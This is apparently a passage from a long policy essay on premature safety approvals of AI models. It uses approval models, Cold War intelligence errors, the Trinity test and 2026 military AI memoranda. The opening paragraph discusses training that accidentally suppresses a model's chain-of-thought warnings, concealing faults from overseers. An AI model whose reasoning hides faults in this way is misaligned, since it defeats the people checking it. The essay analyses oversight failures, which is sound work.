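This run shows that faults can be concealed without anyone intending it. It is not evidence that pressure makes developers hide faults, because it was an accident in a small run that was not part of any production model. Managers who want fewer warnings before a deadline could get the same result by rewarding any change that removes them. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar accidents at Anthropic (CoT is "chain of thought", the model's written reasoning) and argues that they give a misleading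 picture of how current models behave. A drop in warnings is good evidence of safety only if the training could not have suppressed the warnings themselves.

### When the applicant decides how much evidence to collect

Even an applicant that hides nothing can get too many unsafe products approved. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, an applicant does research in public and an evaluator decides whether to approve the product. The applicant gains the same amount from approval whether the product is good or bad. The evaluator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one, so it approves as soon as its expected gain matches its expected loss.

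Suppose an evaluator gains 10 by approving a safe AI model and loses 90 by approving an unsafe one. It breaks even on approval when it is 90 per cent sure that the model is safe. The applicant knows this, so it keeps testing until confidence reaches 90 per cent and then stops, because further tests could only reduce its chance of approval.

If testing is free, nobody minds delay, and 70 of 100 models are safe, the evaluator approves all 70 safe models and about 8 of the 30 unsafe ones. It gains 700 from the safe models and loses 700 on the unsafe ones it approves. The evaluator reads every result correctly and makes no mistake in any single decision, but it ends up no better off than if it had refused every model untested.

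The solution in this case is for the evaluator to set a standard in advance and keep to it. The applicant then has to continue until the truth is clear, and neither kind of error occurs. A sole project could do the same by having its assessors set the required tests and results before anyone has seen the model perform. The hard part is keeping to the standard once the project's leaders can see exactly how far short the model has fallen.

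Henry and Ottaviani's conclusion changes when research is expensive or delay does harm. The applicant then gives up on some good products because testing costs too much, and a strict evaluator, who pays for none of the research, makes this worse. If the costs are high enough, society does better when the applicant decides when to stop. Forethought's sole project has no need to sell anything, so delay costs it no revenue. But if earlier AI would save many lives, delay does great harm, and the case for a very strict assessor is weaker.

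The assumption that developers gain equally from approval whether or not the model is safe also fits AI imperfectly, because developers would suffer in a real catastrophe along with everyone else. It fits better for smaller failures and for rewards that arrive before anyone knows whether the model is safe, such as a promotion for finishing on time.

### Officials who approve too late

The private term in the decision rule can also be negative. When a product causes a disaster, the public asks who approved it. The public seldom sees the patients who died while a good drug was awaiting approval, and those patients may never have heard of the drug. An official who expects blame for a disaster but none for a delay therefore has a personal reason to wait longer than the public would want.

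In the earlier example, the risk starts at 5 per cent and each month's work removes 4 per cent of what remains. Suppose an official fears blame so much that they treat a catastrophe as a loss of 5,000 instead of 1,000. They wait until the risk has fallen to 0.5 per cent, which takes 57 months instead of the optimal 17. The expected loss to the public is then about 62, compared with 50 from approving immediately and 42 from waiting 17 months. Too much caution can therefore be worse for the public than too little, though this depends on the numbers.

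A sole project might be more prone to delaying a launch indefinitely than competing companies are. Bostrom describes how a decision-maker might think "not today" every time the launch date arrives and keep rescheduling. With several competitors, somebody would probably go ahead eventually, but a single dominant actor, or an international body with wide discretion over timing, could keep postponing. If the technology would save lives, the delay would do serious harm.

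Whether an official in a sole AI project has more to fear from disaster or from delay depends partly on who employs them. A drug regulator doesn't develop the drug or promise it to the public. An official inside a project that has taken billions in public money to produce results will have to explain a delay every month, while a disaster is improbable and might come after they have left. Officials also have reason to fear blame only if someone could trace the failure to a decision and people would still be able to blame them afterward. Fear of blame should therefore make them most careful about visible, moderate accidents after public release. It should have much less effect on a decision to let a model do the project's own research in secret, where a mistake could be far worse and few people would know who had approved it. As a result, the same project could delay the release of a useful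 medical model for too long while rushing to use a dangerous one in its own laboratories.

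## Fear that an adversary is ahead

A project that uses a dangerous model for its own research too early can usually give a public reason. The most persuasive is that a foreign state is about to reach the same capability first, which may be true. Leaders who act on a real danger of this kind are not giving in to pressure, but they have to estimate how close the adversary is, and governments have been wrong about this by years.

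### The premises of the argument for haste

The argument for approving the model now is that the adversary is close, that the adversary getting there first would be worse than the added risk of an accident from hurrying, and that the delay under discussion would lose the project its lead.

In numbers, haste pays roughly when

chance that the delay loses the lead × extra harm if the adversary is first > fall in accident risk from waiting × loss from an accident

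Suppose an accident would do 1,000 units of harm, and three more months of testing would cut the chance of an accident from 5 to 4 per cent. The testing would then reduce expected harm by 10 units. Suppose also that an adversary's success would be 200 units worse than the project's own, and that the project's leaders think their lead is equally likely to be anything from zero to 12 months. A three-month delay would then have a one in four chance of losing the lead, which is an expected harm of 50 units. This is more than the testing would prevent, so the project should hurry.

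The conclusion fails if any one of the premises is false. Three months of testing does no harm if the project leads by more than a year, or if it is so far behind that skipping the tests would not let it catch up. If the adversary's success would be only 20 units worse, the expected harm of delay drops to 5 units and the project should wait. A two-week delay would lose the lead about 4 per cent of the time, for an expected harm of about 8 units, so a two-week test that delivered 9 of the 10 units of safety would still be worth running.

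The second premise is the hardest to quantify. It corresponds to enmity in the race model, and it depends on what the adversary would do with its success and how careful it would be. Forethought accepts that it might matter who wins, because some projects are more likely than others to invest in safety, protect their models from theft and avoid lasting totalitarianism. The premise also depends on how long the winner's lead would last. The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb for about four years before an adversary built one too. Someone who expects AI to improve itself very quickly may think that even a short lead would become permanent, and would therefore put the extra harm far above 200.

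The third premise is easier to check, because withholding a safety declaration doesn't always delay the project. Developers can keep training and repairing a model while the assessors withhold it from the army or the public. A ban on using the model for research causes the longest delay, since that research produces the next model. The argument that an adversary is ahead is therefore strongest for internal use, which the fewest outsiders can examine. It is weak for public release, which may help the adversary copy the model.

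### The German bomb

The American atomic project began with a reasonable fear that Germany might be ahead. Scientists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the German government started a formal uranium programme in April 1939. Leading physicists warned President Roosevelt that Germany might have a head start of up to two years, according to *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* (Quinn, 2014).

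By the end of 1942, the Germans had decided that a bomb was unlikely to succeed, and they never built an industrial programme, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*. The Americans didn't know this, so in 1943 they set up the Alsos mission, a group of scientists and soldiers who followed the advancing armies, and sometimes went ahead of them, to find out how far Germany had got. On the first trip, to Italy, two physicists guessed that a German bomb would take at least a decade, but the museum notes that the mission found nothing conclusive there.

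In November 1944, the Alsos mission reached Strasbourg and found documents on Germany's nuclear research. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, later wrote that they showed beyond doubt that Germany had no atomic weapons and lagged far behind in reactor research. The United States tested its first atomic bomb eight months after the discovery.

Germany was not close to a bomb for most of the wartime project, but the Allies needed almost two years and an invasion of Europe to find that out. The discovery did not end the project, and work at Los Alamos continued after Germany's defeat. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whom the museum quotes, describes a gradual shift from building a deterrent against Germany to building a weapon for first use, with Japan in mind. A project may therefore be able to continue without the fear that started it.

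### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, American leaders feared that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. Between 1954 and early 1957, intelligence agencies expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was close to the truth, as Garthoff recounts in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. In the second half of 1957, the Soviets tested an ICBM and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The agencies then changed the expected date to 1958 or 1959 and forecast a huge build-up, a reaction Garthoff calls somewhat panicked.

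| Date of the estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | up to 500 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Later evidence | 4 |

The first and last of these figures come from Garthoff. CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) gives the February 1960 figure, which had hardly changed by that year's presidential election. A memorandum of 6 September 1961, published by the U.S. State Department, gives the June figure and shows that officials already thought it was probably too high. About two weeks later, the formal estimate fell to 10–25. The U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) records that the head of Air Force intelligence still dissented, holding that the Soviets had about 50.

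The analysts had very little evidence on missile deployment. Howard Stoertz, a CIA estimator who reviewed the episode in 1968, wrote that they would have preferred to give no numbers, but defence planners needed some. The analysts also reasoned that a lack of firm evidence of missiles was not evidence that there were none. This was sound reasoning about a country that spanned eight or more time zones and had few cameras over it, but it meant that finding no missiles could never reassure anyone.

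Some of the evidence supported opposite conclusions. The Soviets stopped testing ICBMs for a long period in 1958 and 1959. The CIA, Army and Navy thought the missile had unsolved problems, while the Air Force argued that it had none and that the Soviets were already deploying it. The Air Force also ran America's own bombers and land-based ICBMs, so a large Soviet force would strengthen its case for funding. This doesn't prove that its analysts were biased, but an AI project that assessed its adversary's progress itself would have the same conflict of interest.

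Garthoff adds that estimators thought it prudent to lean towards the worst case, because an underestimate could bring defeat while an overestimate would only mean buying too much insurance. For missiles, the insurance mostly cost money, but for an AI project it would include skipping tests, which carries its own danger. In the earlier example, suppose the true lead is more than a year but cautious analysts put it between zero and six months. The leaders then think a three-month delay would lose the lead half the time, at an expected harm of 100 units. To avoid that harm, they would give up testing that could have cut the risk of an accident by almost ten percentage points, even though the delay would not have lost the lead.

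### The Soviet bomb of 1949

American intelligence made the opposite mistake about the first Soviet atomic bomb. In October 1946 the office that prepared the government's estimates expected it between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 its analysts thought mid-1950 was the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, observes that the projections became more precise but less accurate over time. The analysts repeated the 1953 date on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviets exploded a bomb. The National Security Archive, a research institute, describes another paper that still predicted 1953, issued after the test but three days before President Truman announced it.

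The analysts had good evidence that they were wrong. From January 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. American output was 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium of that purity had no use on such a scale except to extract uranium metal from ore, and the shipments were enough for as much as 60 tons of uranium a month. But prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviets had far less ore than that. The analysts trusted the surveys and concluded that the programme was going badly. The Soviets were mining uranium in the Urals that Western intelligence knew nothing about.

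They also based their estimate of the Soviet timetable on the American project, ignoring what the Soviets had learned from spies and German scientists and the great advantage of knowing that a bomb was possible. In AI too, a follower that knows a method works can skip the dead ends, so the time the leader needed is a poor guide to how long the follower will take.

The Soviet hydrogen bomb was another surprise. The Soviets first tested one in August 1953, only nine months after the first American test, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*.

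### Whether the errors lean one way

During the years of the missile gap, the same agencies underestimated other Soviet forces, so these cases don't show a general habit of exaggerating the adversary. The agencies expected the medium-range bomber force to level off at about 700 aircraft, but by 1960 it was more than twice that size. In 1960 they estimated that the Soviets would need 250 launchers for shorter-range missiles, but the force eventually reached 709. Garthoff attributes this to the estimators projecting American priorities onto Soviet planners. Americans worried about weapons that could cross an ocean, so they assumed the Soviets would build those first, but Soviet planners were at least as worried about nearby NATO bases.

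The direction of the error also seems to depend on what happened recently. Before August 1949 the analysts were complacent about the Soviet bomb. A year later a CIA memorandum credited the Soviets with 25 bombs for use against the United States, when they had no stockpile of ready weapons. Missile forecasts rose sharply after Sputnik, then fell so far after the satellite pictures of 1961 that the agencies may have overcorrected. The U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963) judged that the Soviets were apparently not trying to match American numbers of intercontinental weapons. By 1971 they had 1,450 ICBMs, a total the Air Force had predicted for 1966. This evidence comes from one country's records in one period, and historians write more about spectacular failures than about estimates that were roughly right. It suggests that large errors occur in both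 directions and that overestimates are most likely just after a shock.

But an overestimate is more useful to a leader who wants to hurry, and agencies sometimes changed their views under pressure. In April 1950 the CIA judged that even 200 atomic bombs would not necessarily lead the Soviets to attack. The military intelligence offices and the State Department's analysts all dissented. Two months later the CIA gave way and dropped a judgement that Garthoff considers sensible.

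Secrecy makes such errors hard to correct, because the adversary hides its work and few outsiders can challenge classified estimates. Where fear was too high, new evidence that the adversary could not control settled the matter, and better argument did little. This evidence included captured papers at Strasbourg; photographs from spy planes, which had ended a similar scare about Soviet bombers by 1958; and satellite pictures in 1961. Stoertz explained in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz* (1986) that spy planes could not search enough territory to establish the size of a missile force. Satellites can also photograph a data centre, but a photograph cannot show how capable the model inside it is.

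### The memorandum of January 2026

American officials have already applied the argument for haste to AI. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, sent senior commanders an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself. He described military AI as a race in which speed wins, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum does not define alignment, which in AI research means that a model pursues the aims its developers intend.

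Hegseth's sentence states the argument's conclusion as a general rule. The six unclassified pages contain no estimate of the adversary's progress or of how long a given safety check would take, but they mention America's "lead over our adversaries", which Hegseth wants the military to build on. On the reasoning above, a large lead would be a reason to take more time over each model.

The memorandum then requires the department to be able to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute, and Hegseth lists testing and certification among the areas in which staff must eliminate "blockers". Officials must weigh risks "as if we were at war" and report monthly on how fast their flagship projects deploy AI. The memorandum also requires figures on use and impact, but none on failures.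 An officer who holds a model back for another test therefore faces a private penalty for waiting, in the sense used earlier, because the officer will look slow in the next report whatever the adversary is doing.

The 30-day rule would be a big change, because the armed services routinely take three to six months or longer to authorise software for their networks (Courtney, 2026, *The AI Acquisition Nexus*). Courtney also describes a counterweight, an act that became law three weeks before the memorandum. It requires the department to write security rules for AI and to set up a team that assesses models and defines testing procedures. The board cannot waive those duties, because they are in a statute.

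The memorandum concerns the adoption of models that private companies have already built, tested and usually released. It doesn't cover training, or a developer's use of its own models. The department buys from several suppliers, and Hegseth prefers competition to central planning, so the memorandum doesn't authorize a sole project. It also isn't evidence that anyone has approved an unsafe model yet. But it shows that senior officials can adopt the argument as policy without stating its premises, and the leaders of a sole project could apply the same argument to much earlier and more dangerous steps.

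The rule has since spread to the Navy. In July 2026 its acting secretary, Hung Cao, signed a strategy that repeats the trade-off between slowness and imperfect alignment, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. The Navy wants to run language models and AI agents on warships even when an enemy has cut their communications, which would make it hard for engineers ashore to withdraw a faulty one. The strategy also provides for an "AI War Council" by the end of 2026. Its tasks include authorising wartime changes to the rules on deploying AI before they are needed, according to DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026). It makes sense to settle such rules in peacetime, when people have time to think, but officials who approve looser rules in advance can't know which models will pass under them.

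### How far behind China is

Evidence conflicts on whether the first premise holds for AI today. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in July 2026 that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had fallen from 9 per cent in May to a record low of 6 per cent in June. The gap had averaged 10 to 15 per cent over the previous 12 months. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, put it at about 3 per cent. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of American export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

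These figures don't necessarily conflict, since the last is a forecast and the others are measurements. A percentage gap is also a poor measure of how many months ahead the leader is. If the leading models improve by 1 per cent a month on some index, a 6 per cent gap equals six months, but if they improve by 3 per cent a month, it equals two. A three-month delay for testing would lose the lead only in the second case. Scores also bunch together as models approach the top of a test, so the measured gap can shrink while the leader keeps its advantage at harder work.

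Public comparisons also leave out unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both held back models stronger than the ones they sell, so the American lead may be longer than it appears from published scores, unless Chinese developers are holding back equally strong models.

The effect of the new restrictions is just as uncertain. American labs use plentiful chips to maximize performance, while Chinese firms take a leaner approach that may reduce performance somewhat. Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts left open which approach would yield better results. If the leaner one does, chip controls may slow Chinese firms less than the November forecast implies.

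The third premise depends partly on how much Chinese developers rely on distillation. A developer that learns mainly from American models can follow closely but will find it hard to overtake, and it loses some of its source material if the leader stops releasing models. A sole project that paused and kept its strongest model in-house might then lose its lead more slowly than the published gap implies. If distillation is a minor factor, the Chinese developers would keep advancing at nearly their usual speed.

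People can use data to debate the gap between American and Chinese AI because companies in both countries publish or sell models that anyone can test. If each country moved its best work into a closed national project, that evidence would disappear, and each government would depend on its intelligence services to estimate the other's progress, as in 1957.

### Whether a larger lead would buy time

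Fear of an adversary can still be reasonable, and some haste is rational when the race is close and the adversary's success would be terrible. Someone who planned in 1948 for a Soviet bomb in mid-1953 would have been nearly four years too late. A government that dismissed every warning as another false alarm like the missile gap could similarly underestimate an adversary's progress in AI.

Forethought points out that faster American development might reduce racing, because a country with a longer lead can slow down later without falling behind. The extra time would be most valuable between human-level AI and superintelligence, when the danger of losing control first becomes serious. Suppose a project would reach human-level AI nine months ahead of its adversary, and faster work on computing and basic research could extend that lead to 15 months. The project could then spend a year on safety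 at the crucial stage and still be ahead, provided that the adversary didn't speed up in response. So it matters which work the project speeds up. Building data centres faster lengthens the lead without lowering the standard of proof for any model, but skipping tests on a finished model sacrifices the safety that the longer lead was meant to make possible.

An adversary may well speed up in response to a national AI project. According to Garthoff, American analysts in the Cold War almost never considered that the Soviet programmes they were estimating might partly be a reaction to American ones. A national project to beat China could create the threat that was used to justify it, and each new sign of Chinese progress would then seem to confirm that its founders had been right.

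The leaders would also have to be willing to use up their lead on a pause when one was needed. Forethought's warning about the politics of a pause applies here, because the leaders of a project founded to beat China would by then have told the public for years that every month counts. The director would have to explain to Congress why the project had paused while the adversary caught up, probably without revealing what the tests had found. Hegseth's memorandum already treats the American lead as something to extend, and doesn't specify how long a lead would be enough.

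## The Trinity test and the Potsdam Conference

A project's leaders can feel pressure to meet a date even when nobody is close to overtaking them. By July 1945 Germany had surrendered, and the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the American bomb, had no commercial rivals. On 16 July it set off the first nuclear explosion, a test code-named Trinity, although its own forecaster expected better weather two or three days later. President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam in Germany, and General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, wanted Truman to know by then whether the bomb worked.

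The device worked by implosion, in which high explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction starts. Carr explains in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), a history written at the Los Alamos laboratory, that most of the scientists were unwilling to use such a new mechanism in combat without testing it first. They had to judge whether it was safe to explode the device in the New Mexico desert, about 30 miles from the nearest towns. The main danger to outsiders was fallout, the radioactive debris that rises with the cloud and settles downwind.

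### How the project chose 16 July

The project first planned the test for 4 July. On 14 June, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, replaced that date with a window from 13 to 23 July, according to *Project Trinity, 1945-1946*, Maag and Rohrer's report for the Defense Nuclear Agency. The ten-day window would have left time to wait for good weather.

On 30 June a committee asked every division for the earliest date it could meet, and found that the bomb and some of the more important experiments could not be ready before 16 July. Kenneth Bainbridge, the test's director, writes in *Trinity* that the project had by then made commitments in Washington to fire as soon after 15 July as possible (Bainbridge, 1976). Jack Hubbard, the chief meteorologist, predicted better weather for the 18th or 19th and considered the 16th only a possible date. The committee still chose the 16th because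 it was the first day the project could fire, and because of Potsdam nobody planned to wait longer for better weather.

*The Trinity Test*, a reconstruction for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, describes more of a negotiation. Groves asked for 14 July, the test team insisted on the 17th, and on 7 July Oppenheimer told Groves that the 16th was the earliest possible date. This compromise fell between the periods for which Hubbard had initially projected the best weather, 18 to 21 July, and the second best, 12 to 14 July.

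To meet the date, the laboratory had to repair faulty blocks of high explosive, because it had too few sound ones for both the test device and a trial copy without plutonium. George Kistiakowsky, who led the explosives work, spent most of a night opening the faulty blocks with a dental drill and filling the air pockets with molten explosive. He later acknowledged that an explosion would have killed him instantly.

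The schedule that Bainbridge's team circulated on 3 July still made the test conditional. It would take place on the 16th "if weather permits".

### Safety judgements before the test

Until a few weeks before the test, the planners treated fallout as a minor problem. In June two Los Alamos scientists, Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, warned of a "definite danger" that radioactive dust would fall on nearby towns and force their evacuation. They estimated that a person there could receive about 22 roentgens (the unit of radiation exposure then in use) in the hours after the explosion, according to the National Security Archive (2024), which has published their memorandum. The laboratory normally limited its own workers to 0.1 roentgens a day.

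Hirschfelder recalled that very few people believed them. Louis Hempelmann and James Nolan, the doctors in charge of radiation safety, replied that serious harm to townspeople was less likely than the memorandum suggested, but accepted that an evacuation might be necessary. Hirschfelder and Magee may have become less worried themselves. Carr's notes cite a memorandum they sent to Bainbridge on 6 July, titled "Improbability of Danger from Active Material Falling From Cloud".

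Oppenheimer was more confident than any of them. On 27 June he wrote to Groves that even on the most extreme assumptions no community would receive a serious dose, and that in his opinion nobody outside the controlled area would be "measurably exposed". He had some evidence from a rehearsal on 7 May, when the team blew up about 100 tons of explosive laced with radioactive material. Nearly all of that material rose into the sky, and Hempelmann later judged that very little had probably come down. But the explosion to come was about 200 times as large as the rehearsal. Oppenheimer also directed the laboratory that had built the bomb, and Groves was pressing for a date.

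Groves did not welcome safety planning. Nolan flew to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to get the plan approved, and recalled years later that Groves asked whether he was "a Hearst propagandist", a reference to the newspaper chain. Groves gave way only after Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, intervened. An evacuation would attract reporters, and Groves wanted to keep the bomb secret from Japan. He also feared that the Army would be held liable if anything went wrong, according to *Safety and the Trinity Test*, an account on the website of OSTI, the Energy Department's scientific information office. The Army sent radiation monitors into the surrounding country partly because it feared lawsuits and wanted records that would stand up in court. But Groves dismissed the idea of warning residents in advance, because he wanted to keep the test secret.

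Two days before the test, the doctors set a public exposure limit of 75 roentgens over two weeks. They also "raised" the upper safe limit at the peak of the fallout to 15 roentgens an hour. Warren had earlier said he would start to worry at 10. Loosening a standard after leaders have fixed a date is one sign of a premature declaration, but the evidence here is weak. The histories give no reason for the change, and 75 roentgens is within the range of 60 to 100 that Oppenheimer had approved on 10 July as grounds for evacuation.

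The doctors also seem to have believed their numbers. Hempelmann and Nolan had assured Bainbridge that 68 roentgens over two weeks would cause no permanent injury and that a fatal dose would be at least ten times higher. They were thinking of radiation sickness. Specialists had not yet turned their attention to cancers that might appear decades later, and the monitoring plan covered radiation from outside the body but not radioactive material that people might breathe in or swallow. Those gaps came mostly from ignorance, and a few more days would not have been enough to fix them.

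The Army stationed an evacuation detachment near the site. Carr counts 144 soldiers with 140 vehicles, while other accounts give as many as 160 soldiers. They had tents and food for about 450 people for two days. Intelligence agents tried to map where everyone within 40 miles lived, and only the physicist Joseph Hoffman had the authority to order an evacuation. Hempelmann remembered "feverish activity" to make the monitoring plan flexible enough for whatever wind was blowing on the day. Because the date had been fixed first, the doctors had to prepare for almost any weather instead of choosing it.

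### The night of 15 July

The plan was to fire at 4:00 in the morning, when most people nearby would be asleep and few would see the flash. Oppenheimer, Bainbridge, Hubbard and Groves's deputy, General Thomas Farrell, would decide half an hour before the shot whether to go ahead. According to Bainbridge, a single vote against would stop it. None of the four was a doctor. The medical group's own instructions limited it to giving advice, except in an emergency, so it could stop the test over fallout only by persuading one of the four to vote against it.

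Rain and lightning arrived during the night. Lightning was unlikely to set off the bomb, because the team had grounded its tower. The rain was more serious, since it could wash concentrated radioactive material out of the bomb's cloud onto a small area. Many people at the site worried that the test would slip by several days, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History notes that any delay would have been a heavy psychological strain.

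The leaders had three choices. They could fire on time in the storm and heavily contaminate the surrounding land. They could postpone the test to another day, which meant Truman would begin talks without the result. Or they could wait for the rain to pass and fire closer to dawn, when more people would be awake. They chose to wait, and the rain stopped at about 4:00. Around 4:45, Hubbard forecast that conditions at 5:30 would be "possible but not ideal". The final approval came at 5:10, and the bomb exploded at about 5:30, roughly half an hour before dawn.

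Carr concludes that the leaders sacrificed security for safety and for the demands of international politics. They gave up an hour and a half of darkness, though it is hard to know how much secrecy they lost as a result. People saw the flash all over New Mexico, and the next day newspapers carried a prepared story about an exploding ammunition store. The leaders also gave up some of the science. Oppenheimer had asked for aircraft to drop instruments near the explosion, but he cancelled the flight over the site because of the weather. In June the committee had postponed the test partly to make time for important experiments, and this was one of them.

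The day of the test did not change, though Hubbard, the forecaster, had favoured other dates from the start. Groves was still angry with him in 1970, when he wrote that Hubbard "just didn't make a sound prediction".

### The fallout and later estimates of exposure

The explosion was much larger than expected. A few days before the test, the most probable estimate was the equivalent of 4,000 tons of TNT, and the official figure is now 21,000 tons. The cloud split into layers that drifted in different directions, and most of the heavy fallout landed to the northeast.

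At 8:30 that morning Magee measured about 20 roentgens an hour in a canyon 20 miles from the explosion, above the limit of 15. Soon afterwards Hoffman measured exactly 15 in open country east of the hamlet of Bingham. He reported that total doses in the area might reach 90 per cent of the permitted level. But the highest readings came from places where, according to his map, nobody lived, so he did not order an evacuation. The soldiers went home at 1:00 p.m.

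The next day doctors found the Ratliffs, a couple with a young grandson, living about a mile from what the scientists had started to call Hot Canyon. The map was wrong because the Army's survey had missed them and a second ranch. The figures below are estimates that Los Alamos scientists made at the time, with the limits they were using.

| Exposure over two weeks | Roentgens |
|---|---|
| Everyday limit for laboratory workers | 1.4 |
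| Ratliff family | 47 |
| Limit for the public, set two days before the test | 75 |
| A person standing outdoors in Hot Canyon | 100 |

The Ratliffs received less than the emergency limit but more than 30 times what the laboratory allowed its own workers. The estimate covers only external radiation. The family drank rainwater collected from their roof, and it rained the night after the test, so they probably swallowed some fallout as well. Over the next two years, doctors and Army agents made at least seven visits to check on the family's health, under various pretexts. They never explained why, even after the bomb was public knowledge.

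Communications failed during the day. Officials at the base camp told Washington that the danger was decreasing while monitors beyond radio range were still finding fallout more than 100 miles to the north. One monitor, Arthur Breslow, had forgotten his respirator and breathed through a slice of bread as he drove through the dust looking for a working radio.

Nobody suffered an obvious injury, although cattle and dogs had burns. Warren reported to Groves on 21 July that the dust had been a potentially very serious hazard over a band almost 30 miles wide and 90 miles long, and recommended holding any future test at least 150 miles from the nearest population. Hempelmann admitted in 1986 that a few people had probably received too much radiation, but said that neither they nor the laboratory could prove it, "so we just assumed we got away with it."

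Later researchers have struggled to do much better. According to the CDC's reconstruction, every earlier assessment had left out the radiation people took in with air, water and food, and these internal doses could have posed significant risks. The National Security Archive reports that the National Cancer Institute has since estimated that fallout may account for 9.7 per cent of thyroid cancers among people living in New Mexico in 1945, but only 0.3 per cent of all cancers. The institute stresses that the uncertainty is too great for any firm figure.

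### The feared ignition of the atmosphere

The best-known danger of the Trinity test, igniting the atmosphere, had almost nothing to do with the date. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might be hot enough to start a reaction in the air's nitrogen that would spread around the world. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, and other physicists studied the idea. In December 1943 Teller and Emil Konopinski set out the results, which put the safety factor at 60 or more, according to CDC. The physicists could therefore have been wrong by a factor of ten and still concluded that the air would not ignite.

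They had therefore answered the question some 19 months before the test, when nobody had promised a result to a president, and no one reopened the calculation to meet the deadline. In the last hours before the explosion, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would destroy the world. Bainbridge was furious at such talk. Groves was displeased at first but later decided that it had calmed people's nerves.

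The same laboratory could not settle the question of fallout in this way, because the answer depended on the wind, the size of the explosion and where people lived. That judgement stayed open until the last morning, so the deadline could influence it. Developers of advanced AI models have nothing like a calculation that rules out catastrophe by a factor of 60.

### How much the deadline mattered

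Without the Potsdam Conference, the project would probably have waited until the 18th or 19th, the days its forecaster preferred. Its own test window ran to the 23rd. Whether the 16th was premature depends on whether the conference was a good reason, in the public interest, to hurry. A president negotiating over the future of Europe and the war with Japan had a real use for the result, but this public benefit was probably smaller than the urgency at the test site suggested. Truman did not mention the weapon to Stalin until about a week into the conference, and then only informally. If the test had taken place on the 19th, he would still have had the result several days before that conversation.

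A stronger defence of haste is that the country was at war. Soldiers and civilians were dying every day in Asia and the Pacific, and a weapon that might end the fighting could save lives by arriving sooner. This is a good reason not to delay the programme by weeks, but a much weaker reason to test on 16 July rather than 18 July. The project used the uranium bomb on Hiroshima without any full test, so a later Trinity test need not have delayed that attack. The plutonium bomb that destroyed Nagasaki on 9 August might have come two or three days later, if the bombing had been delayed by as much as the test. The timing that Groves defended was also chosen because of the conference, which would have started on the same day however the war was going.

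Waiting may not have protected people living nearby either. On 22 July Warren wrote privately to Nolan, "Boy what a narrow escape." He thought there would have been "a high mortality" if the explosion had taken place in a steady wind, as they had planned. The shifting winds that made the forecast for the 16th so poor had dispersed the fallout. On a day that Hubbard considered better, the wind might have carried a concentrated cloud over an inhabited area. Warren was giving only his own impression a few days after the test, but he was the project's senior doctor and had no reason to exaggerate to a colleague.

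The wish for secrecy and the fear of lawsuits seem to have done more harm than the deadline. CDC's reconstruction finds that these pressures led to decisions that officials would probably not have made in later tests. The Army had soldiers, vehicles and a cover story ready for an evacuation, but it evacuated nobody, even though radiation readings exceeded its own limits. The leaders had given up some secrecy for safety on the night of the test, but with the Ratliffs they put secrecy ahead of safety, and they continued to do so long after the Potsdam Conference ended.

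The deadline reduced a ten-day window to a single morning and left the doctors to prepare for any wind. But the leaders could still refuse to fire because of the weather, and they did so during the storm. Everyone at the site could see the rain, which made the refusal easier to justify, whereas only a few specialists may know about a worrying test result on an AI model. An assessor who wants to stop a launch because of such a result would need a vote on the decision, which the Trinity doctors never had.

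Carr writes that the test would go ahead on 16 July "come what may", while Bainbridge's schedule allowed for the weather. The storm cleared in time, so the leaders only had to weigh a 90-minute delay against the timing of the Potsdam Conference. Nobody knows how the vote would have gone if the rain had lasted until noon.

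## Other safety approvals made under political deadlines

A political deadline is a date set by an outside event or a promise rather than by the readiness of the work. The Potsdam Conference created one for the Trinity test, and elections, new laws and the end of a planning year also create them. Some are useful, since people who need health insurance in January have to be able to buy it before then. But the date doesn't move when the work runs late, so officials have to cut something else, usually the testing.

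### How late work uses up the time for tests

The most important tests require a finished system, so they come last. Suppose a project with a fixed deadline allows 20 months for building and 4 for testing. A 10 per cent overrun in building would halve the testing time, and a 20 per cent overrun would leave none.

Late work also makes the remaining tests less informative. Engineers are still changing the system while testers examine it, so the results may not apply to the version that launches.

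An official who has to sign before the tests are finished can't honestly state that the system passed, but doesn't want to miss the deadline. Officials often call such an approval "initial", "interim" or "conditional" and promise the missing tests for later. This can be reasonable if the early stakes are low, and it at least records what is missing. But it also shifts the burden of proof to the doubters, because after the launch the system stays on unless someone is willing to take away something people already use.

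### Chernobyl's fourth reactor, December 1983

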